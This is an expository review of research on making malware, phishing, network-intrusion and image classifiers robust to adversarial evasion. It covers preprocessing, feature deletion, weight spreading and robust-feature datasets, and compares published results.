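A defender can also remove the easily changed parts of a file before computing features. Abusnaina, Wang and colleagues tested this on Windows programs in *Burning the Adversarial Bridges* (2023). They removed data appended to a program, stripped header and debugging information that it does not need to run, and reset unused bytes between its sections.

The detectors were trained on 12,000 programs, half of them malicious, and tested on 2,817 benign programs and 3,000 malicious ones that first appeared in 2020. EMBER uses many measurements of each program, including header information. The image-based detector treats a program's bytes as a greyscale picture, and MalConv is a neural network that reads the bytes directly. The table gives the share of malware each detector caught at a false alarm rate of 1%.

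| Detector | Preprocessing | Unaltered malware | Header changed | Data added at the end | Benign sections added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | None | 54.5% | 7.3% | 2.4% | 30.7% |
| EMBER | All three steps | 24.5% | 24.5% | 24.5% | 17.5% |
| Image-based | None | 52.2% | 46.5% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
| Image-based | All three steps | 45.5% | 45.5% | 45.5% | 42.1% |
| MalConv | None | 46.9% | 27.4% | 47.9% | 31.2% |
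| MalConv | All three steps | 40.8% | 40.8% | 40.8% | 31.5% |

Preprocessing cancelled the effect of changed headers and added data, but EMBER's detections of unaltered malware fell by more than half. The trade-off was better for the image-based detector, whose detection rate fell by about seven percentage points on unaltered malware but rose from 0.8% to 45.5% on malware with added data. MalConv's rate fell by six points on unaltered malware and did not improve on malware with added data, because added data had not helped malware evade it in the first place.

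None of the three steps removes an added section, because the section is a proper part of the program and looks like any other. Against this attack, EMBER did worse with preprocessing than without it, perhaps because losing the header information left it with less evidence to outweigh the benign additions. Abusnaina and colleagues also built a detector that describes each section separately, so adding a section doesn't change the descriptions of the others. With preprocessing, it caught 51.7% of unaltered malware and 51.3% of malware with added sections.

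One result does not fit the explanation. The preprocessed EMBER detector caught only 5.7% of malware when the attack changed the unused bytes between sections. Preprocessing resets those bytes, so the detection rate should have returned to the usual 24.5%.

Abusnaina and colleagues also submitted the files to five commercial detection engines. Four detected more of the unaltered malware after preprocessing, and one of these improved from 82.2% to 92.6%. The fifth engine's detection rate fell from 89.3% to 83.7%. These figures cover only malicious files, so the engines may have raised more false alarms on stripped benign files.

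Stripping seems to be rare in practice. *DroidBreaker* (2026), a study of attacks on Android detectors, reports that no machine-learning malware detector yet implements such preprocessing, although researchers often call it trivial.

### Removing features that change over time

The features that drift most as software changes are often the ones that attackers can change most easily, so deleting them might help against both drift and attacks. Minnei, Eddoubi and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Data Drift in Android Malware Detection* with Drebin, which adds up the weights of the features it finds in an app. They trained it on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019 and tested it on later apps, quarter by quarter, up to mid-2022.

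The researchers first measured what share of the features in apps from early 2020 had never appeared in the training apps. The share was between 47% and 60% for the names that developers give to an app's components, such as its screens and background services. It was zero for calls to Android's own functions, because Android defines those in advance. The researchers then removed the four groups of component names, which made up about 17,900 of the 30,800 features they counted.

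The smaller detector had about the same precision, meaning that a similar share of the apps it flagged were malicious, but it caught less malware in every quarter. Minnei and colleagues point out that new malware is often only a slightly changed version of older malware, so a component name can stay informative for years even if most names soon disappear.

Deletion may also have failed to help because Drebin has no weight for a name it never saw in training, so new names don't directly affect its score. Deleting the old names doesn't change that, and it removes one way to recognise malware that reuses old components. Deletion would help only if the old names had become misleading.

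*Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time* (2022) found two groups of features in Drebin that had become misleading: features typical of benign apps that malware authors had started to add, and features typical of malware that they had started to drop. The researchers kept 100 unstable features in the detector but limited their weights. Minnei and colleagues also suggest that reducing the influence of unstable features is more promising than removing them.

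A detector may not learn to use stable features even when they are available. *TIF* (2025) reports that Android training data contain stable features that separate the classes well, but that ordinary training often relies on unstable features when they are highly predictive.

Deleting features sometimes improves a detector. In *Unraveling the Key of Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* (2024), removing the features that describe which requests an app responds to raised one detector's F1 score from 0.726 to 0.776. That experiment involved no attacker, so it shows only that the features did not help this detector on ordinary data.

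### When one cheap feature remains

Researchers often delete groups of features to see how much each group contributes. *A Lightweight Hybrid MLP-Based Framework for Real-Time Phishing URL Detection* (2026) reports such a test on a detector that uses 16 features to identify phishing addresses. Removing 11 features that describe the form of the address, such as its length and characters, reduced accuracy by only 2.51 percentage points. The sender of a phishing link has a lot of control over these features, but the test did not measure how easily an attacker could evade the detector before or after they were removed.

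Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of evading phishing detectors in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*. They used 11,055 websites with 30 features, each marked as suspicious, neutral or legitimate, and assigned a cost to every change. Making a suspicious feature of a site's appearance look legitimate costs 2, because an attacker can do it within hours or days. The same change costs 8 for features such as domain age or traffic, which take weeks or months to build up. They then calculated the lowest-cost way for each detected phishing site to evade four types of classifier.

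| Features | Accuracy | Median cost of evasion | Sites unable to evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 92.7–96.5% | 2 | 0% |
| Eight, mostly slow to change | 86.9–90.4% | 2 | 0% |
| The same eight, with the slowest changes partly blocked | 86.9–90.4% | 2 | 0–19% |
| Seven features of appearance | 86.2–87.1% | 1 | 0% |

Cutting the list from 30 features to eight reduced accuracy by about five or six points but did not raise the median cost of evasion. The eight still included the state of the site's security certificate, which an attacker can improve at low cost, and almost all of the lowest-cost evasions began by changing that feature.

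Allagan and colleagues then assumed that attackers could not make the slowest features look fully legitimate. Under this assumption, 17% to 19% of the detected sites could no longer evade the three classifiers built from decision trees, but every site could still evade the fourth classifier, which was linear. When the classifiers used all 30 features, every site could still evade them under the same assumption. Deletion therefore helped only when it left attackers few easy changes and the remaining changes were hard to make.

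They also proved that if a share of detected sites can evade a classifier with one change of the lowest possible cost, then at least that share has an evasion cost no higher than the cost of that change. They concluded that a better type of classifier cannot solve the problem while these low-cost changes remain. But the premise has to hold for each classifier separately, and it might not hold for one that gives no weight to the certificate. Every feature set they used included at least one low-cost feature, so the experiments don't show how accurate a detector without any would be.

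### Replacing the deleted features

Hajaj, Hason and colleagues (2020), in *Less is More*, combined deletion with a search for replacements. They started with nine common features for detecting malicious web domains and kept four that they judged hard to exploit, such as the domain's lifetime. They report two different F1 scores for these four features, 95.81% and 88.78%. The full set of nine scored 92.92%, so it is unclear whether deletion alone helped.

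Adding four new features, including the countries and networks that a site communicates with, then raised the F1 score to 98.42%. This suggests that a defender can drop weak features if better ones are available to replace them. However, the robustness tests changed only one feature at a time, and a real attacker could change several.

Judgements about what attackers can change also differ. Hajaj and colleagues considered one of their new features, the remaining lifetime of a site's security certificate, to be robust because attackers would have to give up their anonymity to pass the validation needed to get a certificate. Allagan and colleagues treat the state of the certificate as one of the cheapest features to change, because attackers can get a basic certificate free within a day. The two features are not identical, but a defender who relied on Hajaj and colleagues' reasoning might keep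 the kind of feature that later gave attackers the easiest way past the detector.

### Deciding what to delete from network traffic

Intrusion detection has a more natural boundary between what attackers can and cannot change. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) assumes that an attacker controls what its own machine sends and when, but not how the victim answers. Under this rule, attackers can change 42 features, including the sizes and timing of outgoing packets. The simulated attacks were restricted by this rule, much as Tong and colleagues restricted theirs by fixing conserved features.

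elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score*, used a more detailed version of the idea to decide what to delete. They give each feature five ratings between 0 and 1, covering matters such as whether the attacker has access to it and whether changing it would break the connection. The score is the fifth root of the product:

PS = (PS₁ · PS₂ · PS₃ · PS₄ · PS₅)^(1/5)

If any rating is zero, the score is zero and the feature is treated as safe to keep. Features that score at least 0.87 count as highly changeable. This threshold is the fifth root of one half, which is the score of a feature with one rating of 0.5 and four ratings of 1.

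By this measure, 18 of 47 features in one public dataset and 31 of 88 in another were highly changeable. elShehaby and Matrawy report that detectors without these features still performed well and were much harder to evade. The ratings depend on expert judgement, as does the choice of features in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*. The researchers advise adjusting the ratings for each network.

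A feature with a low score can still be untrustworthy. Network addresses and port numbers score zero because changing them can break the attack. Roy and Minu found that, in laboratory datasets, these features can reveal which machine the experimenters used for the attacks. Deleting features only because attackers can change them could therefore leave a detector more dependent on such artefacts. elShehaby and Matrawy reduce this risk by replacing each address with the region it belongs to.

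*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) later tested how the number of features affects robustness. The study ranked 123 features by how well each separated the classes, without considering whether an attacker could change them, and trained about 2,200 neural networks of different designs. Attacks generally succeeded more often against networks with more features. A simple network with 30 features was harder to fool than deeper, adversarially trained networks with all 123.

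These attacks could change every feature by the same amount, so the attacker could make a larger total change to the input of a network with more features. The comparison with the deeper networks changed both depth and the number of features, so it can't separate their effects. The most resistant networks used units that block information these attacks rely on, so a different attack might work better against them.

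Even in these tests, the networks with the fewest features were not always the most robust. With 30 features, every network had an F1 score of at least 0.995 on unaltered traffic. With 12, the scores fell to between 0.960 and 0.978, and the networks were easier to fool at two of the attack strengths. elShehaby and Matrawy suggest that when a network depends on so few features, even a small change is bound to disturb an important one.

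## Why can deleting features make a classifier easier to fool?

When engineers delete features from a detector and retrain it, the remaining features usually carry more weight. An attacker may then need to change fewer features to fool it.

Suppose a detector flags a file if its malice score reaches 0.5. Clues are features whose presence raises the score. If there are ten clues worth 0.1 each, a malicious file with all ten scores 1.0. Hiding five leaves the score at 0.5, so the attacker must hide six. If the engineers delete eight clues and make the other two worth 0.5 each, the file still scores 1.0, but the attacker only has to hide two.

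This comparison assumes that every clue is equally easy to hide. Suppose eight of the ten clues each take 1 unit of effort to hide and the other two take 10 each. To evade the full detector, the attacker hides six of the easy clues, which takes 6 units. If the engineers keep only the two hard clues, evasion takes 20 units, so deletion helps. It stops helping if the hard clues take 3 units or less each. If the attacker can't hide them at all, as may be the case with conserved features, deletion makes evasion impossible in this example.

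Engineers need to know how hard each feature is for an attacker to change. In Allagan and colleagues' phishing experiments, shortening the feature list did not make evasion harder, because the list still included the security certificate, which attackers can easily improve.

### Replacing one feature with another

In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, Li and Vorobeychik (2014) described another way deletion can help attackers. A spammer can replace the word "money" with "cash" or a misspelling, and the email still serves its purpose. Li and Vorobeychik call this feature cross-substitution. If a filter has features for both "money" and "cash" and both words are common in spam, swapping one for the other gains the spammer little. But if engineers kept only "money" because it was the better predictor, the swap removes evidence of spam without adding any.

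Earlier research usually measured an attacker's effort by counting the changed features. Replacing "money" with "cash" then counts as two changes, one word removed and one added. Li and Vorobeychik grouped interchangeable features and did not count swaps within a group. A filter can look much safer under the earlier measure than under theirs.

The experiments used two email collections, a set of internet advertisements and four types of classifier. Features were ranked by how much they differed between the two classes, and each classifier was trained on the top few, then on progressively more. The simulated attackers had limits on how many attempts they could make and how much cost they would accept.

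The number of features that minimized the error rate tended to be higher with an attacker than without one, whichever way the researchers measured the attacker's effort. When much of the traffic was malicious, evasion could cause most of the errors, and larger groups of interchangeable features made the problem worse. But the ranking of features ignored how easily an attacker could change each one, so the experiments show the danger of deleting features to simplify a classifier, not of deleting them because attackers can manipulate them.

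Li and Vorobeychik's first remedy was to replace each group with a single feature that is present if any member of the group is present. Swapping "money" for "cash" then leaves the classifier's input unchanged. On Enron emails, this method often made significantly fewer errors under attack than two earlier methods designed to resist adversaries. On the other email collection it did relatively poorly, although an ordinary classifier already had a fairly low error rate there. The method depends on the defender listing the right substitutes in advance.

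Their second remedy treats training as a game in which the defender chooses the weights and each attacker then responds. The defender looks for the weights w with the lowest value of

α · (loss on benign examples) + (1 − α) · (loss on malicious examples after the attackers respond) + λ · (sum of absolute weights)

Here α sets the relative importance of false alarms and missed attacks, and λ penalises large weights, which pushes many of them to zero. Training repeatedly adds the attackers' latest responses and solves the problem again. This method made the fewest errors on all three datasets. As the number of attack attempts increased, it gave more features non-zero weights, even though the penalty discouraged this.

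### Choosing features with the attacker in mind

If engineers need a small feature set, they can choose it for security as well as accuracy. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, looked for the set of a given size with the highest value of

G + λ · S

G is the classifier's accuracy without an attack, and S is the average number of changes that a malicious example needs to evade it. The weight λ sets the importance of security. The method adds or removes one feature at a time, and at each step it trains a classifier and simulates attacks for every candidate. This is slow, but engineers usually choose features before they deploy a detector.

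In the spam experiment, each feature recorded whether an email contained a particular word, and the attacker could add or disguise words. The researchers chose between 100 and 400 of 500 words for a linear classifier. Without an attack, it performed about as well as a classifier whose words they had chosen for accuracy alone. Under attack, it always detected significantly more spam than the other at a false alarm rate of 1%, whether the attacker knew the classifier fully or had only trained an imitation on 500 emails. An attacker who knew the selected words and could change 20 of them could still evade it almost every time.

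The results for PDF malware were less clear. The features were counts of 114 keywords, and the attacker could add up to 50 keywords but not remove any. The security-aware feature sets did better on average, but the difference was rarely statistically significant against a fully informed attacker. Against an attacker who had only an imitation of the classifier, the difference was significant for sets of 23, 46 and 68 features, except when the attacker could add only about three keywords.

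The method improved security here mainly by selecting keywords that are more common in malicious files. An attacker who can only add keywords can't lower those counts to make a file look benign. Monotone classifiers also rely on this asymmetry. Zhang, Chan and colleagues suggest using a preference for such keywords as a selection rule, which takes little computation and needs no simulated attacks.

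### Training for missing features

Another approach keeps all the features but trains the classifier to work when some are missing. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, assumed that an adversary could zero out as many as K features of each example. In the opening example, losing any two clues lowers the malicious file's score to 0.8 if the detector has ten clues, but to 0 if it has only two.

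Their method changes the loss of a support vector machine, a common type of classifier that tries to leave a wide margin between the classes. For an example with features x and class y (+1 or −1), the new loss is

max(0, 1 − y(w · x) + s)

The score w · x is the weighted sum of the features. The added term s is the sum of the K largest values of y · w_j · x_j, where each value is one feature's contribution to the correct answer. Training therefore assumes that each example will lose its K most helpful features. Unlike deleting features in advance, this allows the missing features to vary between examples, and the classifier can still use all of them when they are present.

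The researchers first tested this on artificial data with one very informative feature among 20. As they removed that feature from the test data more often, an ordinary support vector machine made more errors, while the new classifier's error rate stayed roughly constant. On handwritten digits, the new classifier also lost less accuracy than the ordinary one when up to 150 of the 784 pixels were missing. The researchers removed these pixels at random, so the test did not measure how the classifier would perform against the adversary it was trained for.

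Globerson and Roweis also tested two spam collections, training on only 50 emails at a time. On one, the new classifier did better even with no words removed, which may mean that the ordinary one had overfitted. On the other, it did better until about 20 words were missing. With more words missing, both classifiers had the same error rate as one that always chose the more common class. For the digits, they had chosen K using separate examples with the same number of missing pixels. A defender facing an unfamiliar attacker would not have such examples.

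*Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* offers two other training methods for the same problem. One is a modified version of the perceptron, a simple algorithm that learns from one example at a time.

### Spreading the weight evenly

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, applied a related idea to the Android malware detector Drebin. Because Drebin's score is a sum of weights, an attacker who changes K features can lower it by at most

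|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_K| ≤ K · (largest absolute weight)

where w₁ to w_K are the K weights with the largest absolute values. For a fixed total weight, the right-hand side is lowest when all the weights are equal in size. The total has to be fixed because shrinking every weight and the threshold in proportion would make no difference to the attacker.

The researchers therefore set upper and lower limits on each weight during training. They trained the detectors on 30,000 apps, using 10,000 features. The largest absolute weight averaged about 2.5 in the ordinary detector and 0.5 in the new one. At a 1% false alarm rate, the ordinary detector's detection rate fell to 60% after a fully informed attacker changed two features, while the new detector's fell that far only after 15 changes. Demontis and colleagues describe this as an improvement of about ten times, although the ratio is 7.5. Without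 an attack, the new detector caught only slightly less malware than the ordinary one.

Making the weights more even also changed which features the attack targeted. The selected limits allowed larger weights for signs of malware than for signs of benign apps, so the most damaging changes against the new detector were mostly removals of features common in malware. Removing features from an app without breaking it is harder than adding them.

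Demontis and colleagues also trained an evenly weighted version using only features from an app's manifest, the file that lists its components and permissions. They assumed that the attacker could add to the manifest but not remove anything from it. Without the features from the app's code, this version caught significantly less malware than the others, even when it wasn't under attack.

Spreading weights evenly across features helps only up to a point. When an attacker changed many features to imitate benign apps, the feature lists of malicious and benign apps became nearly the same. No classifier can reliably separate such apps, so the defender then needs better features.

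### Is evenness a reliable sign of robustness?

Zhang, Chan and colleagues tested whether engineers could judge a detector's security from its weights, without simulating attacks. They trained 200 linear classifiers, each on a different sample, and found almost no correlation between the evenness of the weights and the number of changes needed for evasion. They suggest this is because evenness does not reflect how the features are distributed in the data.

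Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, found a more useful measure. They compared five classifiers on two large collections of Android apps and calculated how evenly the features of each malicious app contributed to its score. This evenness correlated strongly with robustness, whereas the plain gradient gave no reliable information about it. The classifier with limited weights was again particularly robust, though its detection rate was slightly lower.

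The plain gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights, so it is the same for every app. The better measure uses only the features that an app contains, which may explain why Zhang, Chan and colleagues found no correlation. But with only five classifiers, one unusually even and robust detector could account for much of the pattern.

Researchers also disagree about whether spreading weight evenly across features is the right goal. *On Sparse Feature Attacks in Adversarial Learning* (Wang, Liu and Chawla, 2014) recommended penalising the sum of absolute weights as the best defence against attackers who change only a few features. That penalty tends to concentrate weight on fewer features, while the bound that Demontis and colleagues used favours spreading it out.

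The penalty is easier to justify against an attacker who can shift every feature slightly, because the damage then equals the size of the shift times the sum of the absolute weights. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) tested attacks of this kind on network traffic classifiers and found that those with fewer features were generally harder to fool. A defender therefore has more reason to spread the weight across many features when expecting a few large changes than when expecting small changes everywhere.

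### When one change affects many features

Demontis and colleagues measured security by counting changed features, which reflects the attacker's effort only if each additional change makes the attack harder. In the opening example, an attacker who could hide five clues with one action would need only two actions to evade the ten-clue detector, the same number needed to evade the two-clue detector.

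Pierazzi and colleagues tested this with an attack that added code from benign apps to working Android apps. Each addition could change several features at once. The attack evaded both the ordinary and the evenly weighted versions of Drebin with every app that their software modified without an error. Evading the evenly weighted version required changing more features, but the altered apps were similar in size and complexity in the two cases. Adding the code took less than 100 seconds for most apps. Pierazzi and colleagues concluded that counting changed features overestimates the strength of the defence.

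The evenly weighted detector also caught less malware before the attack began. It detected 4,108 of 5,952 malicious test apps (69%), while the ordinary version detected 5,330 (90%). The two detectors may have had different false alarm rates, so these figures do not show exactly how much the even weights reduced detection. But the reduction could be larger than the slight one that Demontis and colleagues found.

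### Can one unnecessary feature destroy robustness?

The results on concentrated weight suggest that extra features can make a detector harder to evade. Wang, Gao and Qi (2016) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*. They prove that a single unnecessary feature can prevent a classifier from being robust, however accurate it is.

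They compare the classifier with an oracle, a process that always gives the true class. For photographs the oracle may be a group of people, and for PDF malware it may be a virtual machine that runs the file and observes its behaviour. A feature is unnecessary if the oracle doesn't use it, even if it helps predict the class.

They call a classifier f strong-robust if, for almost every pair of inputs x and x′,

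P( f(x) = f(x′), given that x and x′ have the same true class and are less than δ apart in the oracle's features ) > 1 − η

where δ and η are small positive numbers. In other words, two inputs that the oracle treats as nearly the same should almost always get the same answer from the classifier.

The theorem on unnecessary features has three conditions:

- Small changes in the classifier's own features almost never change its answer.
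- The classifier uses all the oracle's features and at least one more.
- The features can take any real values, and a norm, such as straight-line distance, measures how far apart two inputs are.

Under these conditions, an attacker can change an input's extra feature by a large amount without changing any of the oracle's features. This fools the classifier only if its score depends on the extra feature. In that case, a large enough change alters the classifier's answer while the true class stays the same.

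Wang, Gao and Qi distinguish four cases:

| Features the classifier uses | Strong-robust? | Can it be accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the oracle's features | Yes | Yes |
| All the oracle's features and some extra | No | Yes |
| Some of the oracle's features and none extra | Yes | No |
| Some of the oracle's features and some extra | No | No |

The theorem is compatible with the opening example because the theorem is about whether an attacker can change the detector's answer at all, while the example is about how many changes the attacker needs. If the attacker can hide every clue while the file stays malicious, then all ten clues are unnecessary in Wang, Gao and Qi's sense. Neither the ten-clue detector nor the two-clue detector is robust by their definition, but the two-clue detector is easier to evade because the attacker has fewer clues to hide.

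The two results also assume different limits on the attacker. In the theorem, a feature can take any value, so an attacker can exploit even a tiny weight by changing the feature's value enough. Drebin's features are either present or absent, so changing one can lower the score by no more than its weight. A single change can evade the detector only if the file's score is already close to the threshold.

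The theorem therefore guarantees protection only if engineers delete every unnecessary feature. If they miss a few, they may even have made evasion easier. They can also delete too much. A classifier that gives every input the same answer is strong-robust, as Wang, Gao and Qi point out, but it is useless.

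## Can non-robust features be filtered out of images?

Engineers can remove a feature from a malware detector by deleting it from the feature list. An image classifier instead takes pixel values as input and learns its own features, each a function of many pixels. Robust and non-robust features are different functions of the same pixels, so deleting pixels to remove a non-robust feature would also affect the robust ones.

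Suppose an image has only two pixels, a and b, with values between 0 and 1. In every cat picture the two values add up to 1.2, and a is larger than b by 0.02. In every dog picture they add up to 0.8, and a is smaller than b by 0.02. An attacker who can shift each value by up to 0.03 can change the sum or the difference by up to 0.06. This is enough to reverse the difference, but not to move the sum past 1.0, the midpoint between cats and dogs. The sum is a robust feature and the difference is a non-robust one.

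Suppose the sum of two pixels, a and b, is a robust feature and their difference is a non-robust one. Deleting b would not separate the two features, because a is half the sum plus half the difference. Replacing both pixels with their average would remove the difference and keep the sum, but this requires knowing the formulas for both features. A deep network computes its features through many layers, and nobody has simple formulas for them.

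### Rebuilding photographs from robust features

Ilyas and colleagues could not edit the features of photographs directly, so they used a robust network to decide what to keep. They built a new training set from CIFAR-10 as follows:

1. Train a network adversarially, so that it relies mainly on robust features.
2. For each training photograph x, pick another training photograph at random as the starting image.
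3. Gradually change the starting image until the robust network's last internal layer gives nearly the same numbers for it as for x.
4. Give the result the label of x.
5. Train a new network on these rebuilt photographs in the ordinary way.

In symbols, step 3 looks for

x_r = the image z with the lowest ‖g(z) − g(x)‖

where g(x) is the list of numbers in the robust network's last internal layer. These numbers are the features that the robust network uses to choose a class. Unlike an adversarial change, the change to the starting image has no size limit, so the result can look like the class of x.

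The aim is for the features in g to predict the class as well as they did before, and for all other features to be uncorrelated with the class. The search starts from a random image so that any feature it leaves alone keeps a value unrelated to the class. This assumes that the search does not alter features outside g.

The table gives accuracy on the original test photographs. The attacker could change each photograph by an overall size of 0.25 or 0.5.

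| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, limit 0.25 | Robust accuracy, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original photographs | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on photographs rebuilt with a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on photographs rebuilt with an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on original photographs | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

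Ordinary training on the photographs rebuilt with a robust network produced a much more robust classifier, but its standard accuracy was about ten points lower. Rebuilding the photographs with an ordinary network did not produce this gain in robustness, so the gain came from the robust network's features rather than the rebuilding itself.

Using the method as a defence, however, requires a robust network to begin with, and that network was better than the new one on every measure. The rebuilt photographs could still save effort by letting others train different architectures without repeating the adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues presented them mainly as evidence that adversarial vulnerability comes partly from the data.

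They also measured the new network's robust accuracy with a limit of 0.25. It was 77.3% on the rebuilt photographs the network had trained on, 62.5% on rebuilt test photographs and 48.3% on ordinary test photographs. About half of the drop therefore came from moving to new photographs, and the other half from moving from rebuilt photographs to ordinary ones.

### Testing with stronger attacks

Ilyas and colleagues used attacks that follow the gradient, the direction in which changing the pixels raises the loss fastest. Robust accuracy hardly changed when they ran one attack for up to 2,500 steps or when they tried another with a different loss. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, repeated the test with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, not all of which use gradients.

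They also tested a training set of their own, made without a robust network. They used kernel regression, a method that predicts the class of an image from its similarity to the training images:

f(x) = K(x, X) · K(X, X)⁻¹ · Y

X is the set of training images, Y is their labels, and K measures how similar two images are. The formula gives the trained classifier's predictions directly, so we can calculate how changing any pixel of a training image would affect them. Tsilivis and colleagues repeatedly attacked a sample of images and then adjusted the training images and their labels to lower the loss on the attacked sample. They chose a K that imitates a very wide neural network, hoping the resulting images would also work for real networks.

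The table gives results for one small network on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Gradient attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on photographs rebuilt with a robust network | 59.2% | 52.9% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on images optimised directly | 72.1% | 67.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on original photographs | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

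Under the gradient attack, training on the optimised images seemed to give twice the robustness of adversarial training, but that robustness disappeared under AutoAttack. Three larger networks also scored below 1% under AutoAttack with either training set. On handwritten digits, a network trained on optimised images scored about 97% under the gradient attack and zero under AutoAttack, where an adversarially trained network still scored 88.8%.

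The networks had become so confident that their gradients were no longer informative. Suppose a network's score for the correct class is 2 higher than its score for the only other class. It then gives the correct class a probability of 88%, and small changes in the scores noticeably change the loss. Multiplying every score by ten raises the gap to 20 and the probability to 99.9999998%. The loss is now almost flat, so an attack that follows its slope makes little progress. But the multiplication doesn't change which class scores highest for any image, so exactly the same altered images fool the network as before.

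Tsilivis and colleagues found this overconfidence with both training sets. The small network trained on rebuilt photographs classified 52.2% of test images correctly under the part of AutoAttack that follows the gradient of the usual loss, but only 0.01% under the part that uses no gradients.

These results may understate the robustness gained by training on the rebuilt photographs. Li and colleagues pointed out that Tsilivis and colleagues had trained without data augmentation, the common practice of randomly flipping and cropping training images, and that this can make a large difference. When Li and colleagues trained a network on rebuilt photographs, it scored 18.9% under AutoAttack with an overall limit of 0.5, close to the 21.9% that Ilyas and colleagues had found with weaker attacks. Tsilivis and colleagues had measured between 0.2% and 6.9% at almost the same limit, using the photographs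 that Ilyas and colleagues had published. So some of the robustness was probably real, but it was far below what adversarial training achieves.

Later work has mostly pursued the idea through dataset distillation, which compresses a large training set into a small artificial one. Distillation alone does not help. Tsilivis and colleagues found that classifiers trained on images distilled only for accuracy had robust accuracies of 0% to 2.5%, even against a simple one-step attack. *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories* (2025) therefore proposes recording how a network's weights change during adversarial training, then designing artificial images that make ordinary training follow a similar path. The method gave more robustness than earlier distillation methods, but those had little robustness to begin with, and it still needs adversarial training to produce the images.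 *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (2025), a survey, describes adversarial robustness as relatively underexplored.

### Why the non-robust features come back

Crawford and colleagues investigated why networks trained on rebuilt photographs are much less robust than the adversarially trained network used to make those photographs. In their version of the experiment, the new network had a robust accuracy of 42.2% for changes of up to 3/255 and 2.0% for changes of up to 8/255, compared with 83.2% and 61.6% for the adversarially trained network.

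At 8/255, fewer than 10% of the successful attacks on the new network seemed to exploit flaws specific to that network. The rest seemed to change features that other copies of the network had also learned. These measurements did not support the possible explanation that the new network had learned only robust features but had flaws that adversarial training would have fixed.

As a further check, Crawford and colleagues rebuilt the photographs again using the new network's features. Like photographs rebuilt with an ordinary network, the results looked like the random starting images and showed little visible trace of their intended class. The new network had therefore learned non-robust features from photographs meant to contain only robust ones.

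In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon had suggested how this could happen. A large pattern that people recognise, such as a dog, contains small patterns that also predict the class, such as the texture of its nose. A feature that responds only to the small pattern may be easy to disrupt, and they call such features entangled with robust ones. A photograph cannot show the whole dog without its parts, so a network trained on it can still rely on the nose texture.

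To test this, they used the relabelling method to train networks that could learn little except non-robust features, and tested them on photographs rebuilt with robust networks. If the two kinds of feature came from separate patterns, the networks should have done no better than guessing, which scores 10% on CIFAR-10. The networks scored between 21.4% and 23.4% with random targets, and between 11.1% and 14.3% with fixed targets, where any robust features they had learned would lead to wrong answers.

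The fixed-target result is more convincing in principle, but its margin over guessing is small. The margin was larger on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where the networks scored 21.8% to 24.4% and guessing would score 11.1% if the classes were equally common. The rebuilt photographs may also have kept some non-robust features from the originals, which the networks could then have recognised directly. Either way, rebuilding had not fully separated the two kinds of feature.

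Another of their results suggests that any filter would have to be specific to one network. An ordinary network correctly classified 79.9% of test photographs rebuilt using a slightly robust network, but only 58.3% of those rebuilt using another ordinary network. Springer and colleagues concluded that networks share robust features more than non-robust ones. Removing one network's non-robust features could therefore leave many that another would learn.

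### Filtering out fine detail

A simpler approach is to remove the detail that people barely notice. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies. Low frequencies are gradual changes, such as the shading of a sky, and high frequencies are rapid changes between neighbouring pixels, such as those in fine texture. A low-pass filter keeps the low frequencies and removes the high ones. Averaging the two pixels in the opening example applies a very small low-pass filter.

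Zhang and colleagues measured how much an ordinary ResNet-50 depends on high frequencies. They filtered the 50,000 ImageNet photographs on which they had compared it with an adversarially trained network, keeping only the frequencies within a certain radius of zero. At a radius of 50, the filter keeps about 16% of the frequencies in a 224-by-224-pixel photograph.

After this filtering, the ordinary network still correctly classified 85.1% of the photographs that both networks had originally got right. It depended much more on fine detail for the 5,002 photographs that only it had got right. With a stronger filter, at a radius of 30, which keeps about 6% of the frequencies, its accuracy on these fell from 100% to 23.7%. High frequencies can therefore help a classifier even when they mean little to a person. However, using a stronger filter for the second group exaggerates the difference between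 the two. Photographs that the adversarially trained network got wrong may also be harder to classify in general, and so more likely to be misclassified after filtering.

Zhang and colleagues filtered the photographs only when testing the network. A network trained on filtered photographs might lose less accuracy, but an attacker could still fool it with changes at low frequencies. If F is the filter, x the image and δ the attacker's change, then

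F(x + δ) = F(x) + F(δ)

The filter does not alter a change made entirely of frequencies it keeps, so F(δ) = δ. Researchers have found changes of this kind that fool image classifiers. In the two-pixel example, averaging protects the classifier only while the attacker's limit is below 0.1 per pixel. Above 0.1, the attacker can reverse the sum too.

### Cleaning the image before classifying it

Other defences are meant to erase an attacker's changes by compressing the image, smoothing it, reducing its number of colours or altering it at random before it reaches the classifier. Many of these looked strong when researchers tested them with attacks designed for the classifier alone. When researchers later accounted for this processing in their tests, most of the apparent robustness usually disappeared.

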